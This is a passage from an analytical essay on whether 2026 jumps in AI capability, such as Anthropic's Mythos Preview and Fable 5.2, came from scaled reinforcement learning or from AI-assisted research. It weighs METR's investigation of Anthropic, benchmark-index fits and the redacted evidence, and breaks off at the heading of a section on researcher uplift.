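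Epoch's other reply is that long reasoning need not remain expensive, because companies can train on it. A company can run a strong model on a problem for a very long time, keep the solutions that pass an automatic check, and train a cheaper model to imitate them. The cheaper model then has some of the strong model's ability without needing such a long search. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra was trained partly on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, and scored about as well as R1 and o1 after an RL stage that took less than 1% of the pretraining compute of its original base model. The cost of reaching a given score has also fallen quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, but the total cost still fell to about a third. Extra inference compute used today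 can therefore improve the next model through training, which Ord's comparison of two neighbouring models can't capture.

### The catch-up argument

RL compute grew very fast at first because it started from almost nothing. OpenAI used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and the two models came out four months apart. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and RL takes 1, increasing RL tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110 units, or only 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100, which is 5.5 times the previous total. At the pace from o1 to o3, RL compute would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. After that, it could grow little faster than the company's whole training budget.

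Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* made this argument in May 2025. It predicted that if RL compute kept growing at the same pace, it would reach the limit within about a year. Its growth would then slow to that of total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year at the time. Nobody outside the companies knew how much compute RL already used. Even for DeepSeek, which published more than most, estimates of RL compute range from about 4% of pretraining compute for R1-Zero to 20% for R1.

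If this argument is right, progress speeds up only temporarily but stays permanently ahead of the old trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates the size of this lead. Time horizons had been doubling about every 3.5 months, compared with every 7 months before 2024. Two years at the faster rate would make them about ten times longer than two years at the old rate, a gain equal to two extra years of progress at the old rate. The essay forecast a return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large part of training compute.

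The slowdown had not happened by November 2026, when METR's new measurements still gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The essay allowed for a slowdown as late as 2027, so the forecast could still come true. But its original reasoning was that companies would reach the limit around mid-2026, and it seems either they reached it later than expected or something else kept the pace up.

### How RL scales, and how much of it companies use

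Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, provide the best public test of whether RL runs out. They used more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia chips, mostly to train a small model on mathematics problems, and found that its pass rate *R* follows an S-curve in training compute *C*:

$$R = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

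*R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting pass rate, and *A* is the ceiling that the model approaches as compute grows without limit. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and *B* is 1. It scores 40% at *C*<sub>mid</sub>. Ten times that compute adds 16 points, raising the score to 56%, and another tenfold increase adds only 3 more, raising it to just under 60%. The formula forecast real runs well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of chip time in their largest run, and the results over the next 50,000 hours closely followed the prediction.

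The ceiling applies only to a fixed model, a fixed set of problems and a fixed method. Increasing the limit on reasoning from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling. In one comparison, a small technical correction, calculating the model's final probabilities more precisely, raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) likewise found that bigger models learned more from the same amount of RL, in tests from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, reports that at Cursor, lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL. A company whose RL has stopped producing gains can therefore get more by starting from a better pretrained model, so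 a jump could occur long after the early gains from RL had ended.

Evidence on how much companies use RL is patchy. According to Ord, xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that its RL already took as much compute as its pretraining, and Ord guessed in October that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of improvement from later training alone. The nearly identical pretraining losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 fit this account. Companies also spend heavily on training tasks. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on RL environments, the simulated workplaces and problem sets used for training.

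Among companies that publish figures, Cursor has scaled RL the furthest relative to pretraining. It reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it increased RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model, until the later training used more compute than pretraining had, and that coding ability kept improving. For Composer 2.5, *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's own training at 85% of the compute. The gains clearly did not stop when later training overtook pretraining. But Composer is a coding specialist built on another company's base model, and Cursor's next project was a much larger model trained from scratch with ten times the total compute. The catch-up argument would lead us to expect this, since a company that already uses most of its compute for RL can only do much more RL by increasing its total compute.

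### What the view explains about Mythos Preview

The pattern of Mythos Preview's gains fits well with the view that reinforcement learning caused them. The model improved most clearly at repairing software and writing exploits, both of which a program can check by running tests or trying the attack. Anthropic found it much weaker at judging its own research ideas, for which no quick check exists. METR later found that models made much less progress on tasks no program can grade, which also fits this view.

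RL could also produce a gain close to that of Mythos Preview, which scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1 on the same index, with ten times the RL compute and almost no change in pretraining loss. OpenAI surely also improved its methods and practice tasks, so not all of the 6.5 points came from compute. Still, if Anthropic gave Mythos Preview several times as much RL as Opus 4.6, that alone could account for a large part of the difference. Ord's essay predicted that one more tenfold increase in RL compute might bring another jump in reasoning before RL became too expensive.

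But Anthropic has not published how much RL Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview received, and the general rise of reasoning models can't explain why Mythos Preview beat the trend. Anthropic had been selling reasoning models since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so the trend already included more than a year of them, and something must have changed between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in particular. Epoch's April study, published nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, leaves the model out and explains only why the earlier trend was steep.

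Longer reasoning is unlikely to be the cause, because Mythos Preview wrote far less than Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, whereas Ord's analysis implies that a big gain should come with much more writing. The shorter output isn't evidence against RL itself, since RL can teach a model to reason more concisely. A larger model that does more in each step would also write less.

Claude Opus 4.7's return to the old trend is harder to explain on this view. RL comes after pretraining, so Anthropic could have applied better tasks or a better RL method to a smaller model without pretraining it again. Perhaps it did not have the time or the chips to give both models the same training. Or perhaps it gave both the same training and the larger model learned more from it, as the experiments on model size suggest. In that case, neither RL nor pretraining alone would have produced the jump, and it could not be divided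 cleanly into a part due to each.

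## The view that AI-assisted research causes them

On this view, each new flagship model goes through the same training stages as its predecessors, but improvements arrive sooner because earlier models do much of the work of finding and testing better data, practice tasks and methods. There was little public evidence for this when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The case became much stronger in November, when METR reported on an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, though most of the details are still secret.

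### From an idea to a compute multiplier

Suppose a researcher thinks of a new way to filter training data. Someone has to write code that applies the filter, train a small model on the filtered data, and compare it with a model trained on the usual data. If the filter helps, the team tries it in larger runs, since some improvements fade as models grow. Most ideas fail at some stage, and the team uses the ones that succeed to train the next flagship model.

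AI can shorten several of these steps, most obviously the coding. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Brinsa recounts the researcher saying that they now try far more ideas with AI's help.

AI can also speed up kernels, the low-level programs that tell a chip how to carry out an operation such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Faster kernels let the same chips do more training and experiments. AI agents can build practice tasks for RL, as Cursor's do. They can also monitor experiments overnight, restart the ones that crash and sort through the results.

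Suppose a typical experiment takes two working days to code, one day to run and half a day to analyse. If AI cuts the coding to two hours and the analysis to two hours, the cycle falls from three and a half days to one and a half. Coding is eight times as fast, but a team can test only 2.3 times as many ideas, because the run still takes a day.

The gains from separate discoveries compound, so testing more ideas has a large effect. If a team tests 100 ideas a year, and one in ten cuts the compute needed for training by 10%, better methods raise its effective compute 2.9-fold in a year. A team that tests 200 ideas raises it 8.2-fold. Capability indexes rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so the second team gains twice as many points a year from its methods. This assumes that the second hundred ideas are as good as the first, and that the company has enough chips to test them all.

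The better model can then help with research on its successor. This explanation causes the most concern because it is the only one that includes such a loop.

### AlphaEvolve

The best-measured early example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) built to improve computer programs. Language models propose changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version. According to Google Cloud, an evolutionary algorithm then picks the versions to combine and change further, and the models use the scores to write the next generation. The method needs no human judgment between rounds, but it works only where a program can measure success.

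AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini, which made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for language models, by up to 32.5%, and found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

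The Gemini figures imply that this kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even eliminating its running time would have saved only about 5%. On the rough conversion from Meta's Llama models, a 1% saving in training compute adds about 0.04 points to the public index, or one day of progress at the recent rate. A 6-point jump would require about 150 such savings.

The effect on engineers' time was much larger. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, which frees those experts for other research. Savings can also be bigger on code that engineers have worked on less. Google DeepMind (2026) later reported that the chemistry software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to make one kind of model train and run about four times as fast. AlphaEvolve shows that AI can improve the training of its successors,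 but its direct savings in 2025 were far too small to cause a capability jump.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) calls it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.3-Codex* reports that early versions helped the team debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

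Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) says that headlines claiming the model built itself overstate what happened, since some ordinary software companies were already using AI for similar work. Such help still matters, because a fault in a large training run can waste days of computing on thousands of chips. But none of these uses involves inventing a new training method, and the list does not show how much sooner the model arrived as a result.

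Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before. The company warns that the figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems.

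On Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold eleven months later. The code that trains a real flagship model probably has far less room for improvement, because expert engineers have already spent years on it. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving is likely a better guide to how much that code can still be sped up.

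These examples show that AI helps with research at every stage, from low-level programming to the analysis of results, but measuring how much it speeds up progress requires data from inside a company.

### METR's investigation

METR's *Independent Assessment* is the only outside study based on such data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes its design. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and analysed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

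The data also covered pretraining, RL, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from the report that Mowshowitz quotes. METR saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but it neither asked for nor received access to try those models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa writes that the access was better than METR had expected.

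METR is mostly independent of Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question.

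Mowshowitz notes that METR had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR found an acceleration because it was looking for one.

### How much faster Anthropic is progressing

METR's main estimate is that progress on Anthropic's index, the AECI, has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15.

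METR also used evidence other than the index to reach its overall judgment. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said they would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The unreleased models raised the estimate somewhat. According to Mowshowitz, an earlier figure from the system card for one of Anthropic's smaller models was about 1.7 times.

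The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the shape of the curve that converts scores into ability. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

This assumption matters because the newest models score close to the maximum on many tests. Suppose one model raises a benchmark score from 50% to 75% and a later one raises it from 90% to 95%. On the S-curve that the public index uses, the later gain is 68% as large as the earlier one. On a similar-looking curve based on the normal distribution, it is only 54% as large. The choice of curve affects the estimated pace of recent models more than that of older ones, so it changes the ratio between the two paces.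 The increasing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks, which METR acknowledges, makes the problem worse.

The ratio also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. First, the index may have underrated Anthropic's progress before October 2025, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison and 1.9 too high. Second, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The rivals' scores would then overstate their ability, and adding them could distort the scale and make 1.4 too low.

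The public evidence is not enough to decide between these explanations. The difference is large: if the earlier rate was 15 points a year, a ratio of 1.4 puts the current rate at 21 points a year, and a ratio of 1.9 puts it at 28.5. Every estimate in METR's range is above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but a doubling is much less certain than the headline figure makes it seem.

All these estimates concern well-specified tasks, whose results can be graded by a program or against an answer key. METR is unsure how far the gains extend to open-ended work. That uncertainty matters especially for the view that AI speeds up its own development, because choosing the next experiment is open-ended. If models are improving more slowly at this, they may keep making research faster without taking over the decisions about what to study.

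### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Steady growth in compute adds about the same number of points every year, so compute could speed up progress only by growing faster. If training compute was growing fivefold a year and the Llama conversion roughly holds for Anthropic's index, compute would have to grow about 200-fold a year to double the pace from 15 to 30 points a year. Nothing known about Anthropic's training runs suggests that compute grew that fast.

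Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that also counting experiment compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. The figure is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace has risen from 15 to 30 points a year, AI accounts for 12 of the 15 extra points. Without AI, Anthropic would then progress at 18 points a year, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast.

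The table repeats this calculation for other estimates of the total acceleration. Every row uses an earlier rate of 15 points a year and an AI share of 80%. METR proposed the 80% share only for its central estimate, so the other rows are rougher.

| Present pace compared with the old | Points a year now | Points a year without AI | Speedup due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 19.5 | 15.9 | 1.2 times |
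| 1.4 times | 21 | 16.2 | 1.3 times |
| 2 times | 30 | 18 | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 45 | 21 | 2.1 times |

AI's effect could therefore be anything from a modest help to a doubling of the pace, even if METR has the share exactly right.

Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One person METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers saw "signs of life". METR attributes the extra speed mainly to people getting more done with AI, not to AI doing research alone.

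METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, interprets the report to mean that a mixture of causes started the faster pace and AI now keeps it going.

This is possible, but it requires a coincidence. Suppose the pace doubled in late 2025, with AI accounting for 5 of the 15 extra points a year and other causes for 10. By October 2026, on METR's estimate, AI accounted for 12 and other causes for 3. The other causes must have faded just as AI's contribution grew, leaving the total about the same. That could have happened if, for instance, Anthropic's researchers made an unusual number of discoveries in late 2025 and then used them up. The pace may also have kept rising through 2026, with too few models to detect it.

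Large-scale RL is a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes started in 2024, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply got the same boost from it that OpenAI had gotten a year earlier. Nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on the public ECI roughly doubled its pace in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025, and this is visible on the index without any unreleased models. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speedup, because the coding agents of 2024 were not good enough.

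This would also help explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when other companies are included. OpenAI was already progressing quickly for much of the earlier period, so adding its models would make that period look faster. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period at Anthropic as a reason its estimate might be too high.

There are two problems with the RL explanation. First, it doesn't by itself explain why the benefits took another eight months to appear after Anthropic started selling reasoning models in February 2025, though Anthropic may have begun using RL on a very large scale only later that year. Second, METR saw internal data on RL, including how much compute Anthropic used for it, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. If a late expansion of RL were the main cause, those data should have shown signs of it, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

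### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say when they depended on information it could not show. METR lists what it had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

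The most serious redaction is probably the estimates of algorithmic progress, which would show how fast Anthropic was finding compute multipliers. AI-assisted research is supposed to speed this up. The public has mainly the AECI, and nobody can work out AI's share from it. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are also redacted. Readers can therefore examine much of the case that progress sped up, but very little of the case that AI caused it.

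Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and agreed with many of METR's conclusions. "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much," McCandlish wrote, in a post that Brinsa quotes. Anthropic has incentives both to emphasize the speedup and to downplay it. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, but faster progress due to AI also brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy.

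METR's conclusion is more credible than a similar statement from Anthropic would be, because METR chose its own methods and had no payment at stake. Still, the 80% figure is a small team's subjective estimate, and METR says the evidence the team saw has several plausible interpretations. It is reasonable to accept that AI was contributing substantially by October 2026, but to put little weight on the exact percentage.

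### How this fits with Anthropic's account in April

In April, Anthropic said that human researchers had made the advances behind Mythos Preview without significant help from AI. METR's later assessment is consistent with this because it measures something different. Anthropic was describing who made the discoveries behind one model, most of them before February 2026, while METR was estimating how much of the whole company's extra speed in October 2026 would disappear without AI. Every important idea in October could still come from a person, even if AI accounted for most of the acceleration by helping people test those ideas sooner.

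AI models also became much more useful between the two periods. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. The rate was therefore about 26% in November 2025, when much of the research for Mythos Preview was probably under way. Claude could already help with routine code then, but researchers would have had to do most of the difficult engineering themselves. By October 2026, they had been using Mythos Preview or something better for nearly eight months.

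Anthropic's own estimates rose over the same months. The system card for Mythos Preview put AI's overall effect on research progress "well short of" a doubling, as METR (2026) noted in July. In August, one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times by METR's calculation, and the company wrote that the acceleration might plausibly have passed 2 times. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

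These figures don't all measure the same thing, and part of the rise may be a correction of an estimate that was too low in April. But they are consistent with METR's assessment that AI's contribution was small or moderate when Anthropic developed Mythos Preview and much larger by the autumn. AI-assisted research is therefore a weak explanation of the April jump, and at most explains why it came some weeks or months early. It is a much better explanation of why Anthropic's later models, including the unreleased ones that METR saw, kept improving quickly.

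## Whether the jumps are single steps or a lasting faster pace

If AI now does much of the work of improving AI, Mythos Preview should be part of a lasting increase in the pace of progress. If Anthropic instead moved up a size tier or made one good discovery, the gain should be a single step, with its later models staying a fixed distance above the old trend. These are the first predictions on which the explanations clearly differ, and results from later models can test them.

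An unusually large increase in training compute complicates the test. Todd points out that such an increase brings future progress forward, and that a company can't keep increasing compute at that rate. Its next models might improve slowly until they were back on the old trend.

AI-assisted research does not guarantee a lasting faster pace either. Cotra argues that faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the new pace. If that help rose once and then levelled off, progress would speed up for a while and then slow down again, much like a single step. A company could also sustain a faster pace without AI's help by making a large discovery every few months.

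### Why one model cannot decide

On Anthropic's internal index, the old trend rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. If the jump was a single step, later models would stay 5.8 points above the old trend. If the pace doubled, the gap would grow by 13.6 points a year, reaching 5.8 points after about five months. The table shows the gap in each case.

| Months after the change | Single step | Doubled pace | Difference |
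|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 13.6 | 7.8 |

The error bars are large compared with the difference between the two paths. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic gives a score of 162.1 with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3, an error of four or five points either way. With that much error, one model's score can hardly distinguish the two paths until about nine months after the change. After a year, the paths differ by 7.8 points, clearly more than the error. Averaging several models' scores helps only to a limited extent, because the scores rely on many of the same tests and share any bias in them.

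Nobody knows when a faster pace would have begun. METR puts the change in October 2025. If the pace doubled then, an April model would have been 6 or 7 points above the old trend line. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, which fits a doubled pace since October almost as well as it fits a single step in April.

### The Opus models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the old trend line, which is within the margin of error. This supports a single step rather than a lasting faster pace, because faster research across the whole company should have improved Opus 4.7 too.

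There are three replies. First, Opus 4.7 is probably a smaller model than Mythos Preview, and a trend in the company's best models is weak evidence about its second best. Anthropic itself leaves Opus 4.7 out of the slope ratio for this reason. Second, the timing of Opus 4.7 makes it a weak test. If the pace had doubled when Opus 4.6 came out in February, Opus 4.7 should have been 2.6 points above the line, only 1.6 points higher than it was. Third, Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's output. Opus 4.7 might otherwise have fallen below the line, so its score may not reflect what ordinary research was achieving.

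Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, is a somewhat better test because more time had passed. Anthropic scored it at 155.5 on a reduced set of 11 benchmarks, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. The gain of 1.4 points over Opus 4.7 in six weeks is about 12 points a year, close to the old pace. If the pace had doubled since February, Opus 4.8 would have been about 4 points above the old trend line, but Anthropic later described it as on trend.

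On 24 July, Opus 5 became the first Opus model to score above the trend. Its score was nominally the highest Anthropic had measured, though statistically indistinguishable from Claude Mythos 5's 161.3. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* places the model on the higher line set by the Mythos models, at half their price. Price is only a rough guide to size, but the lower price suggests that Opus 5 is smaller, which is evidence against the April gain having come from size alone. Anthropic could have matched Mythos 5 with a smaller model by applying the same methods to it or by training it on the larger model's output.

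Anthropic did not interpret Opus 5 as a further change of slope, but said the evidence was inconclusive. The old trend line, as read from the Opus 4.8 results, reaches about 156.5 on 24 July, which is 5.6 points below Opus 5. A single step would produce almost exactly that gap. But Anthropic refits the index with each release, and Mythos Preview was near 161 on its original chart, so the true gap could be closer to 3 points. A doubled pace since February would predict a similar gap to a single step, 6.3 points, because Opus 5 arrived almost exactly when the two paths cross.

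### The acceleration estimates since July

If the jump were a single step, the slope ratio should fall towards 1 as new models come out, but the published estimates rose. In July, Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration. Its September system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and the card for its newest Haiku, the smallest tier, estimated about 1.7. In November, METR, which also had scores for unreleased models, estimated 1.9, or 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

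This rise is weaker evidence for a lasting faster pace than it looks, because a fitted line can exaggerate a single step. Suppose a company releases evenly spaced models for a year and gains an extra 5.8 points at once halfway through. An ordinary straight line fitted to those models tilts to pass through the low first half and the high second half, so it rises 8.7 points a year faster than the old trend. That is 1.64 times the old pace, so one step could come close to producing the Haiku figure. It could not easily produce a ratio of 1.9, although METR's interval starts at 1.5.

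Comparing unreleased models with older ones also requires consistent dates. Anthropic's staff used both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2 for at least six weeks before their announcements. If an analyst dates unreleased models by when staff first used them and older models by their release, that mismatch alone raises the newest models by about 1.7 points relative to the old trend. This is too small to explain a doubling over a full year, but it matters when the slope depends on only a few models.

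Anthropic's safety threshold concerns a sustained doubling, so a single step would not cross it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to Anthropic's November decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier. The main estimate of 1.9 is just below a doubling, and the measurements are too imprecise to distinguish it from 2.

### The public index

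The public index, which compares all companies, showed no break in its trend in the spring. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Thirteen models, not including Mythos Preview, set a record between then and June 2026, and their scores all fall within about 2 points of a fitted straight line.

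In the spring, Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the fitted line and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 0.5 points above it, both within the error. No model beat the record in the rest of June or in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 each scored about a point below it.

The trend may have broken in November. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, compared with the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The line through the earlier records reaches about 168 on 9 November, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 therefore looks 6 points, or five months, ahead of trend, about the same lead that Mythos Preview had on Anthropic's own index.

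Perhaps half of that lead comes from Epoch AI's refitting of the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had given GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164. Fable 5.1 was at 166 by 23 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6 Astra was at 169 by November. Comparing Fable 5.2's 174 with GPT-6 Astra's 169 is safer, since both scores come from the same edition. That is a gain of 5 points in about two months, when the usual pace would bring 2 or 3, so Fable 5.2 is two to three months ahead of that pace.

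On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. A secret discovery at Anthropic would have left OpenAI behind, so the near tie suggests that the jump came from something both companies had, such as larger training runs, similar RL or comparable help from AI. They could also have made separate advances at about the same time. The two models came out too close together to show much about what comes next. Like Anthropic's index in April, the public index in November showed a lead at one date, with no later models to test it.

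Anthropic's own models tell a different story from the frontier as a whole. The table uses their scores on the public index.

| Period | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 16.9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 8.1 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 7.5 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 11.5 | 27 |

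The last row compares scores from different editions of the index. Subtracting 2 or 3 points for the refit lowers its rate to 20 to 23 points a year. With that correction, Anthropic's pace was much the same in all three periods since September 2025, and about 1.7 times its earlier pace. The faster pace began with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, before Mythos Preview, so a single step in April can't explain it.

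Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals for part of that time, since Sonnet 4.5 was about 5 points below the frontier line at release and Fable 5 was slightly above it. But if Anthropic had only been catching up, its pace should have slowed to about 14 points a year after June, and apparently it did not. By the same calculation, OpenAI's best models rose by about 17 points a year both before and after April.

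These rates are imprecise because, over four months, the errors in two scores can change the annual rate by 6 to 10 points. The evidence that the pace held after June also depends on Fable 5.2 alone. Still, three fast periods in a row are better evidence than one high score, and they favour a lasting faster pace at Anthropic over a single step. Mythos Preview may have added a step on top of the faster pace, as it does in dprkay's fit.

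### The Remote Labor Index

Scores have risen more sharply on a test based on paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 reports 41.3% for the new model, compared with about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which had come out in September.

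The score rose by about 18 percentage points in eleven months, then by another 20 in about two. Much of this contrast arises because scores follow an S-curve as ability increases, and the curve is steepest near 50%. After the correction used earlier for coding tests, the gains are 2.3 units of ability in the first period and 1.0 in the second. Measured this way, the monthly pace rose two- to threefold, compared with about sixfold in percentage points.

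Even a threefold rise over two months doesn't show whether progress jumped once or has moved to a lasting faster pace. Anthropic also compared a model from its larger tier with Opus 5.5, though GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as Opus 5.5, which suggests that 21% was a fair measure of the frontier in September. The result does show that the November gain extended beyond academic tests, but the gain was not large enough to make the models dependable employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its staff.

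### Observations that would settle the matter

Six more months of public scores would largely settle whether Fable 5.2 was a single step or part of a lasting faster pace. If it was a single step and the old pace resumes, the record should rise from 174 to about 181 by May 2027. At double the old pace, it would reach 188. If the companies only brought forward progress that would have come later, it would stay near 174 for some months. The first two forecasts differ by 7 points, which is more than twice the usual error for one model. This comparison requires all the scores to come from the same edition of the index.

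Anthropic's next Opus and Haiku models would help show whether the jump reflects a faster pace or a move to a larger tier. If models of unchanged size and training compute keep gaining more than 20 points a year, bigger training runs can't be the reason. A general speedup in research should also raise scores in many fields, so if most new gains come from one field, companies have probably targeted it in training. Lee reports scores that vary by field, with GPT-6 Astra at 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167.

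More tests that the best models still fail would narrow the error bars, especially if Epoch AI and Anthropic also ran older models on them. Anthropic could provide better evidence now by publishing the completion date, training compute and score of each unreleased model, along with the estimates of algorithmic progress that it removed from METR's report. If compute multipliers have been arriving faster every quarter since late 2025, the faster pace is real, but it could still come from hiring, more experiment compute or a run of good human ideas rather than from AI-assisted research.

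## How much AI speeds up the researchers

AI-assisted research can explain a lasting speedup in AI progress only if AI greatly increases how much researchers get done. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, which implies a large increase. But estimates of this researcher uplift range from a factor of slightly below 1, meaning AI slows people down, to about 12. The highest estimates all come from asking people how much AI helps them.

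### What researchers report

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains with each generation of models.

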